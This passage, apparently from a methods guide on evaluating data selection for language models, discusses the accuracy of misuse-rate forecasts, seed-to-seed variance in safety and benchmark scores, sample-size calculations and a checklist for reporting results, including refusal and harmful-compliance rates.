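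In tests on Claude models, 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test and deployment sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, and all assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as the test prompts.

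These methods can show that a subset made a model ten or a hundred times more likely to fail, but not reliably that it doubled the rate of a rare failure, because their estimates can be off by a factor of three or more.

### Seeds and random draws

Adding test prompts reduces the uncertainty about one trained model's score, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the sampling error for a 1,000-item test was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

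Safety scores vary between runs too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five runs that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores for a 1B Llama model trained on Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that measures of cognitive bias varied slightly more across three seeds than MMLU did, so a stable MMLU score doesn't guarantee that other behaviour is stable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one language task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across five seeds (a variance of 18.22).

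If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of δ with 80% power takes about 15.7(σ/δ)² runs of each kind. If σ is one point, a two-point difference takes about four runs of each kind and a one-point difference about 16. The required number is slightly higher when σ is estimated from only a few runs.

The random control's scores vary because each draw contains different examples and each run uses a different seed. Both may contribute to the 2.4-point range across the five OpenHermes draws. Researchers can separate the two effects by training with several seeds on one draw and comparing the spread in scores with the spread across draws. If the selector depends on chance, for example because it trains a small scoring model, they should rerun it as well.

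A selected subset may beat every random draw by luck. If it is no better than random, it takes 19 draws to reduce its chance of beating them all to 5%.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who claims that a subset beats the full dataset should report:

- the selector, its settings and every alternative tried
- scores for the full pool, the selected subset and several random subsets of the same size, with the spread across seeds and draws
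- the epochs, steps and training tokens for each run
- any test items that guided the selection, and results on a test that played no part in it
- overlap with the tests, separately for the pool and each subset
- fixed-answer scores, raw and length-controlled win rates, and results from judges made by different developers
- results by category, with the number of prompts in each
- the number of refusals in each training set, and of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
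- rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal, with confidence intervals
- the number of responses that each judge declined to score or scored unreadably
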